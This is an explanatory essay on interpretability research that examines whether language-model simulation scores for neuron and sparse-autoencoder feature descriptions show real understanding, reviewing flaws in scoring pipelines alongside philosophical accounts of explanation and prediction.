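# Does predicting a network feature's activations amount to understanding it?

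## What does it mean to predict a feature's activations?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One common method divides the network into small units and gives each a short description of what it responds to. To test a description, researchers have a reader, usually a language model, use it to estimate where the unit will be active in a new piece of writing. A program then compares these estimates with the unit's actual activity. A close match counts in favour of the description. Whether it also means that anyone understands the unit is harder to answer, and depends largely on what the comparison measures.

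### Neurons, features and descriptions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, and neurons do much of the computation in each layer. A neuron is a small formula that multiplies each number it receives from earlier in the network by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that token. The activation is at or near zero on most tokens, and the neuron "fires" when it is well above zero.

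Many neurons stand for more than one thing. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions (separate numbers in a layer's activity), so concepts have to share dimensions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and also on mentions of Los Angeles. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and no simple description fits it.

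A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the sharing. It rewrites the activity of a layer on token $x$, a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, as a sum:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the layer's activity, $f_i(x)$ is zero or positive and gives how much of that direction the token adds, and $b$ is a constant. There are far more directions ($m$) than dimensions in the layer, and training keeps almost all the $f_i(x)$ at zero on any one token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs in which fewer than 60 were non-zero at a time, out of as many as 131,000.

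A feature is a single neuron or a direction such as $d_i$ that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. The activation of an SAE feature is $f_i(x)$. A description is a short text stating what a feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires in phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", which their language model described as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Most of the literature calls these texts "explanations", but that word is too strong because they state only when a feature fires, not why.

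### The OpenAI procedure of 2023

People used to write descriptions by hand after looking through examples, but nobody can do that for hundreds of thousands of units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is a much smaller and older model, with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

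*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), a later attempt to improve OpenAI's method, describes how that method begins. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts from the training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts that contained its highest activations. They set negative activations to zero and scaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Then they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the number beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the neuron.

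In the test that followed, GPT-4 received the description and further excerpts, this time without activations, and had to predict each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. In this role, GPT-4 is called the simulator. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces one case, neuron 131 in layer 5, which GPT-4 described as firing on citations. The test passage quotes the Testament of Moses, with chapter and verse in brackets, and the survey prints the true and simulated activations one above the other.

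The choice of test excerpts matters because neurons fire rarely, and a handful of random excerpts may contain no firing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore reported one set of results on five random excerpts and another on a mixture of five random excerpts and five in which the neuron fires strongly. The mixture gives steadier numbers but is biased towards strong firings.

### The simulation score

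The last step reduces each neuron to a single number, the simulation score. It is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted activations $p_t$ over all the test tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

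Take six tokens on which a neuron's true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0. A simulator working from a description predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. Both series average about 1.67. The top of the fraction comes to 63.3 and the bottom to 65.4, so the score is about 0.97. That is close to perfect, and yet the description missed one of the two occasions on which the neuron fired. Other predictions for the same six tokens do worse:

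| Predicted activations | What the prediction gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | the strong firing only | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | both firings, but not their relative strength | 0.81 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 | the weak firing only | 0.05 |

So the simulator that predicts both firings scores lower than the one that predicts only one. The correlation mostly measures whether the large numbers fall in the right places. If a neuron fired strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles, the description "mentions of Socrates" could score very well even though it leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. The overall scale of a prediction doesn't affect its score, so 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 also scores 0.97.

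Bills and colleagues checked the correlation against a more demanding measure, which they called ablation scoring. They overwrote a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output with the predicted activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron held at its average}}$$

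so that 1 means the predictions did the work of the real activations and 0 means they did no better than a constant. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, the team found the correlation a reasonable proxy for this measure and mostly used the correlation because it was far cheaper. The team also checked that people preferred the descriptions with high scores, since a simulator might in principle succeed with a text that no human reader could make sense of.

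### What the procedure found

The results are from 2023 and cover a small model, but they set the terms in which researchers still discuss the method. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, about a third of one percent of the 307,200. The "vast majority" scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average as about 0.15, with lower values in the later layers. Lee and colleagues got an average of about 0.12 on randomly chosen neurons when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and a cheaper model did the simulating. OpenAI added that most of the well-described neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

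Scores rose somewhat with stronger describers and fell with larger networks under study. One experiment suggests that scores were low partly because the units being described were neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that the neurons of layer 10 averaged 0.147, whereas directions the team had searched for in the same layer averaged 0.718 on the mixed excerpts. The comparison favors the directions, because the search adjusted each one to raise its score. Even so, it shows that a layer can contain units that are far more predictable than its neurons, and researchers hope SAEs will find such units too.

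Researchers have kept using the correlation after moving on from the models it was first tried on. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that splitting a neuron's activations into several meanings and revising the description of each works better than writing descriptions in one go.

For SAE features, many researchers now use yes-or-no tests. In detection, a language model reads a description of the feature and a whole passage, then predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens.

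Paulo and colleagues prefer these yes-or-no tests because an SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so the task is mainly to predict whether it fires, not how strongly. The tests also need far less computing, and they penalize false alarms. Zhang and Wang cite an example from OpenAI's later work in which the description "stop" scores highly for a feature that actually fires on "don't stop" or "can't stop". A test with enough ordinary uses of "stop" would expose the mistake. Zhang and Wang report a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the combined yes-or-no scores, so the two kinds of test overlap but aren't interchangeable.

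### Simulatability

Researchers first used prediction to test how well people understood whole models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gave a strict version of this idea, which is known as simulatability. To fully understand a model, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Few large models meet this standard, and Lipton pointed out that even a linear model fails once it has enough terms.

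Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a standard that is easier to measure, which they called forward simulation. An experimenter shows a person an explanation and an input, and the person has to give the model's output. The person can use any method, so they may succeed by finding a shortcut that happens to agree with the model, whereas meeting Lipton's standard requires them to run the model themselves.

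A test of this kind is useful because people are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on human subjects. Only two clearly improved the subjects' predictions, each in one setting, and the subjects' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark built on simulatability, argues for the test on the grounds that a completely faithful and complete explanation would by definition allow accurate prediction on new inputs. Someone who cannot predict the model therefore lacks something, though being able to predict it doesn't show that nothing is missing. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats simulatability as a lower bound, a task that people must be able to do before anyone calls a model interpretable. *Does Explanation Correctness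 Matter?* (2026) counts prediction as one of several abilities that can demonstrate understanding. Its argument for using the test depends on subjects having no outside knowledge or visual intuition to draw on, so that success must come from some grasp of the rule.

Nobody can simulate a large language model in their head. Lipton also described a second kind of transparency, decomposability, in which each part of a model has an intuitive meaning, as a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with blood pressure above a certain value. The OpenAI procedure in effect combines this with forward simulation by testing, for each part of the network, whether a reader of its description can predict its activations. It also replaces the human reader with a language model. *ConSim*, a later framework that does the same for whole models, gives the usual reason, that human studies of simulatability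 are very hard to run on a large scale. The replacement makes the condition about outside knowledge harder to meet, because a language model knows a great deal about text before it reads any description. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a simulator can bypass the explanation entirely.

### What the authors themselves held back from claiming

OpenAI pointed out that its descriptions treat a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text and leave out the neuron's effect on the rest of the network, so a high score does not show what that effect is. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would predict its activations equally well in either case.

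The descriptions also leave out the mechanism that makes the neuron fire. OpenAI therefore warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it may only describe a correlation. Suppose the neuron for citations really responds to digits inside brackets. The description "citations" would score well on ordinary prose, where the two nearly always occur together, but it would fail on computer code, where bracketed digits have other uses. Some neurons may also stand for a single concept that people have no word for, in which case a short description will score badly even if the neuron responds consistently to that concept.

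Whether prediction amounts to understanding is four questions, each needing different evidence. The first is whether the prediction is real, meaning that the simulator could not have done as well without the description. The second is whether a real prediction is enough for understanding when it covers neither mechanism nor effect. Descriptions of neurons fell well short on effect in 2023, when *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even the most confident ones had "little to no causal efficacy". The third is who has the understanding if a language model makes predictions that no person could. The fourth is what people may do on the basis of a predictive description, for instance whether they may pass a model as safe because the features described as "deception" did not activate.

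## Does a high score show that the description did the predicting?

A simulator sees the test passages as well as the description, and the passages alone can reveal whether the feature fires. A program chooses the passages, cuts them to length and, for fuzzing, marks some of their tokens. If it does this differently for passages in which the feature fires, a simulator that detects the difference can predict the activations without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how well such shortcuts work.

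### Passing the test without the description

Chen drew 500 random features from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their descriptions and past test results. The features came from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, and the site held 1,001 fuzzing runs for them. In nearly all of these runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B had judged whether the marked tokens in a set of passages fitted the description. A typical set has 20 passages in which the feature fires and five in which it doesn't.

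Neuronpedia cuts each firing passage down to 17 tokens around its strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth, or middle, token in 91.3% of them. The program then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum, which almost always includes the ninth. The other five passages contain no activation, so the program marks random positions in them. But it resets its random-number generator to the same seed each time, so it keeps picking the same positions, which rarely include the ninth.

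This makes the description unnecessary. Someone who says "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing passages accepted and the share of other passages rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens its program marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version the site had run. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in the non-firing passages. If those positions were all random, about a fifth of the non-firing passages would have a mark on the ninth token by luck, and the rule would get 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule then scores higher on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A second shortcut, counting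 the marks, avoids this problem because it ignores their positions. It gets 0.969 because the program puts more marks in the non-firing passages (3.6 on average, against 1.9 in the firing ones).

The simulation score has the same weakness on these passages. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on the ninth token of 20 passages, nowhere else in them, and not at all in the other five. Predicting 1 on every ninth token and 0 elsewhere then gives a correlation of 0.89. More generally, when a feature fires only on middle tokens, this prediction scores

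$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all tokens that are middle tokens (here 1/17) and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the activations on the middle tokens divided by their mean (here 0.5). Nothing in the formula depends on a description. Real features also fire on neighbouring tokens, which lowers the score, but Chen still measured an average of 0.732.

Other programs leave different clues. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2, a small Google model, use passages of 127 tokens with the peak anywhere. Checking the middle token is nearly useless there (0.552), but counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. This comparison covers only 12 features. OpenAI's published files for GPT-2 XL list the five passages with the highest activations first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none afterwards gives an average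 correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut, and Chen found the rule only after looking at the data, which favours the rule. Still, the comparison shows that a prediction can beat GPT-4's score by separating active passages from inactive ones, without picking out a single token.

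### What the language models relied on

The language models may not have used the shortcut. Chen looked for passages in which following the mark on the ninth token would give the wrong answer, and found only 16 for each of three models on the first 50 features. In 11 of these, the feature fired but the ninth token had no mark, and the models accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. In the other five, the ninth token was marked but the feature didn't fire, and the models rejected all five. This suggests they were judging the words, though 16 passages are too few to be sure. It is less clear whether they were influenced by the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting marks worked well, but those features may be easier to judge anyway.

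A more direct check is to shuffle the descriptions between features, so that a simulator might get the description of a feature for legal terms while it predicts the activations of a feature for colours. The passages and the simulator stay the same. Any score that remains must come from the passages or from the simulator's general tendency to predict firing on certain words. A simulator that always predicted firing on rare nouns could do fairly well on many features, and it would do equally well with the wrong descriptions. A score of 0.3 therefore has to be compared with the shuffled score, and if that is also 0.3, the description contributed nothing.

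Chen ran this check on 64-token windows of ordinary web text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere, which removed the position clue. Each of the 49 features had about ten windows, half of them around a firing and half random. The main simulator was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when it was given the real descriptions and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. Always predicting the same position gave 0.015, even when the best position was chosen afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, got 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

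So the descriptions help a simulator predict, but only moderately, since a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in the activations.

The ranking of features also stayed fairly similar. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's cropped passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the clean windows, higher than their correlation of 0.512 with the scores of the middle-token rule. By a criterion Chen had fixed in advance, the data did not show that the position clue had reordered the features. But the test wasn't very sensitive. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings, it reliably detected reordering only if position made up at least 70% of the mixture. The scores themselves were clearly lower on the clean windows. Jev averaged 0.478 on the cropped passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the clean windows. The clean windows are also longer and contain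 a larger share of random text, so the clue may not explain the whole drop.

Shuffling the descriptions shows whether a simulator used them, but only a comparison with a predictor that never had them shows whether it needed them. On the cropped passages, shuffling removed 94% of Jev's score, so Jev was clearly using the descriptions, yet it did worse than someone predicting the ninth token every time. A wrong description can also make a simulator do worse than it would with none, so the drop from shuffling can exaggerate how much the descriptions help. Chen trained a small network to predict firing on the cropped passages. It scored 0.526 on new features, and shuffling the descriptions cut this to 31% of its value. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% of the full score.

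### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Even when a description does the predicting, it may describe something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies kept nothing learned from text, except in one version that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so a word's input was different each time it appeared. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, then tested the descriptions with fuzzing and detection.

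On the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that the scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer.

Random networks score well because random weights still turn the same word into similar numbers each time. An SAE can then find a feature for the word "trainers", another for "papers", and another that fires on "Stark" in both Starkville and Tony Stark. A language model can easily describe many such features, and its descriptions do predict when the features fire. But the network only preserved a regularity that was already in the text.

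Heap and colleagues could see a difference once they measured how many different tokens a feature responds to. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

which is zero for a feature that fires on one token only. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, whereas in the random ones it stayed low. The trained models also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. In the random models, the wider a feature's spread, the worse its description did.

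So the average score doesn't show a difference that is visible in individual features. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average is no evidence that SAEs have found something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing. For individual features, a high score means more when the feature fires on many different words with a common meaning than when it fires on a single word.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had found something similar inside BERT, an early language model from Google. For each of 25 neurons, the team collected the ten sentences with the highest activations in a given dataset, and two people looked for a pattern in each set. Both found one in 80% of the sets. The team repeated this for 33 random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, and both people found a pattern in 82% of the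 sets. They both found one in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT represents similar sentences by similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the network.

### Descriptions that cover only part of the firing

Bolukbasi and colleagues called their result an illusion because the patterns changed with the dataset. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they were sentences that began with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. A team that wrote and tested its description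 on Quora alone could get a good score for "questions about song meanings" without learning about the neuron's other patterns.

The same can happen within a single dataset if the description comes from the strongest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on every image. For an average neuron, the 100 images that activated it most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for only about 1.5% of its effect, while the top half of the images accounted for 77%.

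Weaker firings often came from images quite different from those that produced the strongest ones. Neuron 136 fired most strongly on snow and skiing, and at lower levels on dog-like animals. Existing methods described only the snow. These 2024 results are for images, but the problem extends to language models, where OpenAI's procedure also based its descriptions on the five excerpts with the strongest activations.

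Drawing test passages at random doesn't solve this, because features fire rarely. If a feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, as in an example from Zhang and Wang, there is more than a 90% chance that it never fires in ten random 64-token excerpts. A simulator that always predicts "does not fire" would then get every token right.

They instead sort passages by how strongly they activate the feature and show a language model one weak, one medium and one strong example, without the activations. The model must order the three using only the description, and an answer counts only if the whole order is right, so guessing succeeds one time in six. To check the method, they built 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and one that swapped the medium and strong activations. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting strength on a scale like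 OpenAI's did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22, which is unsurprising because they ignore strength.

Zhang and Wang then ran the ranking test on over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs. They sorted the features by dominance, the share of an SAE's total activation that a feature accounts for on an average token. The rankings were correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This small difference appears in 65.2% of the SAEs, but in two of the seven designs they tested, the rankings were slightly more accurate for the dominant features. The difference still matters when interpreting average scores, because an average over all features gives a barely active feature the same weight as one that accounts for much of the activity.

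Two checks make it less likely that dominant features score lower only because they are harder to put into words. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fire equally often. They also trained SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where no language model had to judge anything, and found that dominant features were less likely to fire for only one concept. So some of the features that SAEs use most seem to be polysemantic, and ordinary scores don't reveal this.

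### How much depends on the draw

A description can also score well because the passages drawn for the test happen to suit it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much the scores for the same feature changed when they varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the language model that wrote the description, or the wording of the description. They used SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with roughly 100 to 270 features in each condition.

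Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in the same feature's score from one condition to another. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the test changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can come out slightly negative when there is no agreement at all. For Pythia-160M the results were:

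| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description hardly affects its simulation score, but drawing new passages changes the score a lot. On Pythia-160M, which passages were drawn accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE, which researchers often want to compare, accounted for less than 7%. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed.

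The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, even though the ranking of individual features changed. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets would. Someone who picks the "best understood" features from a single run may largely be picking features that scored well by chance.

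Some of the change in scores between sources is legitimate. Wikipedia may contain little that activates a feature for computer code, so that feature's score should differ there. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between the Pile and C4, two large collections of mostly general text, where specialised features are a less convincing explanation.

Chen found much higher reliability for Jev's scores. By comparing two halves of the same set, Chen estimated it at 0.925 on the cropped passages and 0.888 on the clean windows. These estimates used one description per feature and a different simulator on a different network, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. The low values from van der Ben and colleagues may not apply to every way of computing a simulation score, but they show that researchers can't assume a score is stable without checking. When Chen compared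 several descriptions of the same feature, the best-scoring description differed between two halves of the same set of passages for 25% to 31% of features.

A stable result alone isn't enough either. The rule that checks the ninth token would give much the same result on every sample from Neuronpedia, but that result would provide no information about the descriptions.

### What a sound test of prediction needs

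The passages must not give the answer away. For simulation, Chen's solution is to cut natural text at random positions. For fuzzing, the marks in firing and non-firing passages have to follow the same distribution. Let TV be the largest difference between the two kinds of passage in how often any given set of mark patterns occurs. The balanced accuracy of any rule that looks only at marks is then at most

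$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

If the distributions are identical, TV is zero and the best possible result is 0.5. One way to make them identical is to give each non-firing passage the marks of a randomly chosen firing passage of the same length. Chen derived this fix but has not yet tried it.

The activations also have to be correct, and mistakes are easy to make. GPT-2 small produces unusually large numbers at the first position of a text, and the SAE that Chen studied needs a special marker there. When Chen recomputed the activations, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it.

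The test passages should be new to the model that wrote the description. Chen found that delphi, a widely used program for these tests, reuses a random seed, so the describing model had already received 10 of each feature's 50 test passages. Oikarinen and Weng say that the describing model and the simulator should be different models, because a wrong description could score high if both make the same mistake.

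The passages should also include weak, medium and strong firings, and come from more than one kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several random draws and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. They also want the top features from different draws to overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance.

Each score needs baselines. A shuffled description shows whether the simulator used the description, the best shortcut shows how much can be predicted from the passages alone, and a randomised network shows how much of the score doesn't depend on the network having learned anything. Chen's clean windows have the first two baselines. Another would be a simulator that is trained on which words tend to make features fire and reads the same windows, but gets no description. Chen trained such a predictor only for the cropped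 passages, where it came close to the full score. We don't know how much of Jev's 0.331 it would match on clean text, and that figure is based on 49 features of one SAE.

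## Is successful prediction the same as understanding?

An invented case avoids all of these doubts. A language model reads fifty passages marked with a feature's activations, then predicts the activations in new passages. Its predictions correlate with the true values at 0.9. The correlation stays that high on new samples of text from several sources, and it falls to zero when the model is given a different feature's examples instead. But nobody has found a word or phrase for what the feature's activations have in common, and nobody can say why it fires. A correlation of 0.9 is far above what researchers usually get, but the case is useful because it includes successful prediction and nothing else that could pass for understanding.

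Philosophers of science have argued about cases like this since the 1940s, though their examples are mostly storms, shadows and planets.

### One logical form for explanation and prediction

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim described an explanation as a deductive argument. Its premises are general laws $L_1, \dots, L_r$ and statements of particular conditions $C_1, \dots, C_k$, and its conclusion $E$ reports the event that someone wants to explain:

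$$L_1, \dots, L_r,\; C_1, \dots, C_k \;\vdash\; E$$

Suppose a car's radiator cracks on a cold night. The explanation uses the laws that water freezes below 0°C, that it expands as it freezes, and that metal breaks under enough pressure. It also uses the conditions that the radiator was full of water and tightly closed, and that the temperature fell to −10°C. Anyone who had known all this the evening before could have used the same argument to predict the crack. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether people already know that the event happened. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

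Hempel later split the thesis in two. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, quotes a passage in which Hempel says that an explanation lets us understand an event in the sense that it shows the event "was to be expected".

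The thesis gives odd results when applied to features. When a language model outputs "7" for a token, the output contains no law or deduction, so by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard it explains nothing, even if the model's predictions score 0.9. By the same standard, anyone with the network's weights can explain every activation, because the network's equations and the tokens of the passage together imply the exact value. These equations hold for every possible text and play the same role in the deduction as laws, though one could object that equations for a single network aren't laws. If they count as laws, every activation of every feature has had a complete explanation since training ended, and that hasn't made the features any less puzzling.

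The best-known counterexamples are derivations that predict well and explain nothing. When a barometer falls sharply, a storm usually follows, so the barometer is a good basis for predicting the storm. It doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The flagpole example goes back to Sylvain Bromberger. If a pole has height $h$ and the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

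$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

When the sun is at 37°, a 15-metre pole casts a shadow of about 20 metres, and the calculation explains why the shadow is that long. The same equation, $h = s\tan\theta$, also lets us calculate the pole's height from its shadow, but hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 15 metres tall.

Both mistakes are possible with the unnamed feature. The feature may respond to one pattern in the text while the language model tracks another that usually comes with it. As with the shadow, the prediction may also rely on something that couldn't have caused the activation. Models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right, so an activation can depend only on the current token and earlier ones, but a simulator that reads the whole passage can also use later words. If a feature fires at the start of a joke, laughter two sentences later helps to predict the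 firing even though it came too late to cause it.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three reasons why a model may predict accurately. The model may have found a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accidental regularity in its training data. If predictions of the unnamed feature's activations are accurate on new text from several sources, an accidental regularity is unlikely, but either of the other two could still be the reason.

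The same work calls prediction necessary, though not sufficient, for deep understanding. Whether it is necessary is open to dispute. Michael Scriven's example was paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, most of whom never get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the syphilis, though nobody could have predicted it. Hempel replied that such an explanation is incomplete. Similarly, suppose a feature fires on one in five occurrences of some pattern and never without it, and the pattern makes up 1% of all tokens. A simulator that predicts firing on every occurrence scores only about 0.45, although it has the right trigger. So a low score doesn't prove that nobody knows what triggers a feature.

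Stephen Toulmin found the same separation between prediction and understanding in the history of science. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), he compared the astronomers of Babylon with the Ionian philosophers of early Greece. The Babylonians forecast eclipses by doing arithmetic on long records of past eclipses, with no account of what the sun and moon were doing. The Ionians had theories about the heavens but could forecast very little. Toulmin argued that the Babylonians lacked understanding, however accurate their forecasts were. He also pointed to Darwin's theory, which biologists use to explain how species arose but not to predict new ones.

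### Why an oracle is not a theory

The Babylonians at least knew how they arrived at their forecasts. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) imagined an oracle whose predictions always come true, but nobody can see how it makes them. Scientists wouldn't call the oracle a theory, although it would be the best one possible if science aimed only at correct predictions. Each prediction would look arbitrary to them. They would want to open this black box, and finding another black box inside wouldn't help. De Regt and Dieks require that a theory's users see where its predictions come from and have a sense of what it implies for a particular case.

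The argument partly rests on what scientists want. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), which retells it, likewise says that scientists "would not be satisfied" with an oracle. An opponent could answer that satisfaction is psychological and doesn't affect how good the predictions are. According to Chirimuuta, De Regt replies that scientists can't use a theory to model new situations unless it is intelligible to them.

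De Regt and Dieks call this quality intelligibility. By their criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a certain context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Kinetic theory, for example, treats a gas as a collection of molecules that bounce off the walls of their container. A physicist who knows this can see, without solving any equation, that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

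The criterion requires a theory, and researchers have none for the unnamed feature. They have only fifty marked passages and a language model that somehow continues the pattern. They can find out whether the feature would fire more strongly if the passage were in French, or if the writer were being sarcastic, by running the language model, but that is equivalent to doing an exact calculation. They have no expectation of their own before they see the result.

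By this criterion, an ordinary description that scores 0.4 can be better than a black box that scores 0.9. For example, Paulo and colleagues' language model described one feature as verbs and prepositions of directional movement. From that description, a reader can tell at once that the feature should stop activating if "were forced to retreat" becomes "were forced to apologise".

Two qualifications soften this verdict. De Regt's criterion is relative to people's skills. A researcher who spent weeks with the feature's examples might learn to guess correctly where it fires, as a wine taster can recognise a region without being able to say how. She would then have a feeling for its consequences, though the feature would still have no name. The criterion is also only a sufficient condition, as a review of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, points out in Notre Dame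 Philosophical Reviews, so failing it doesn't prove that a theory is unintelligible.

De Regt requires more than intelligibility, however. In his 2017 book, he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. The reviewer objects that these conditions seem to let in just-so stories, which are easy to follow, consistent and made up to fit the facts. De Regt also accepts that in some contexts a shadow explains the height of a flagpole, which the reviewer regards as accepting an unwelcome consequence of his view. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, add that an expert can be fluent in astrology while thinking it is fantasy.

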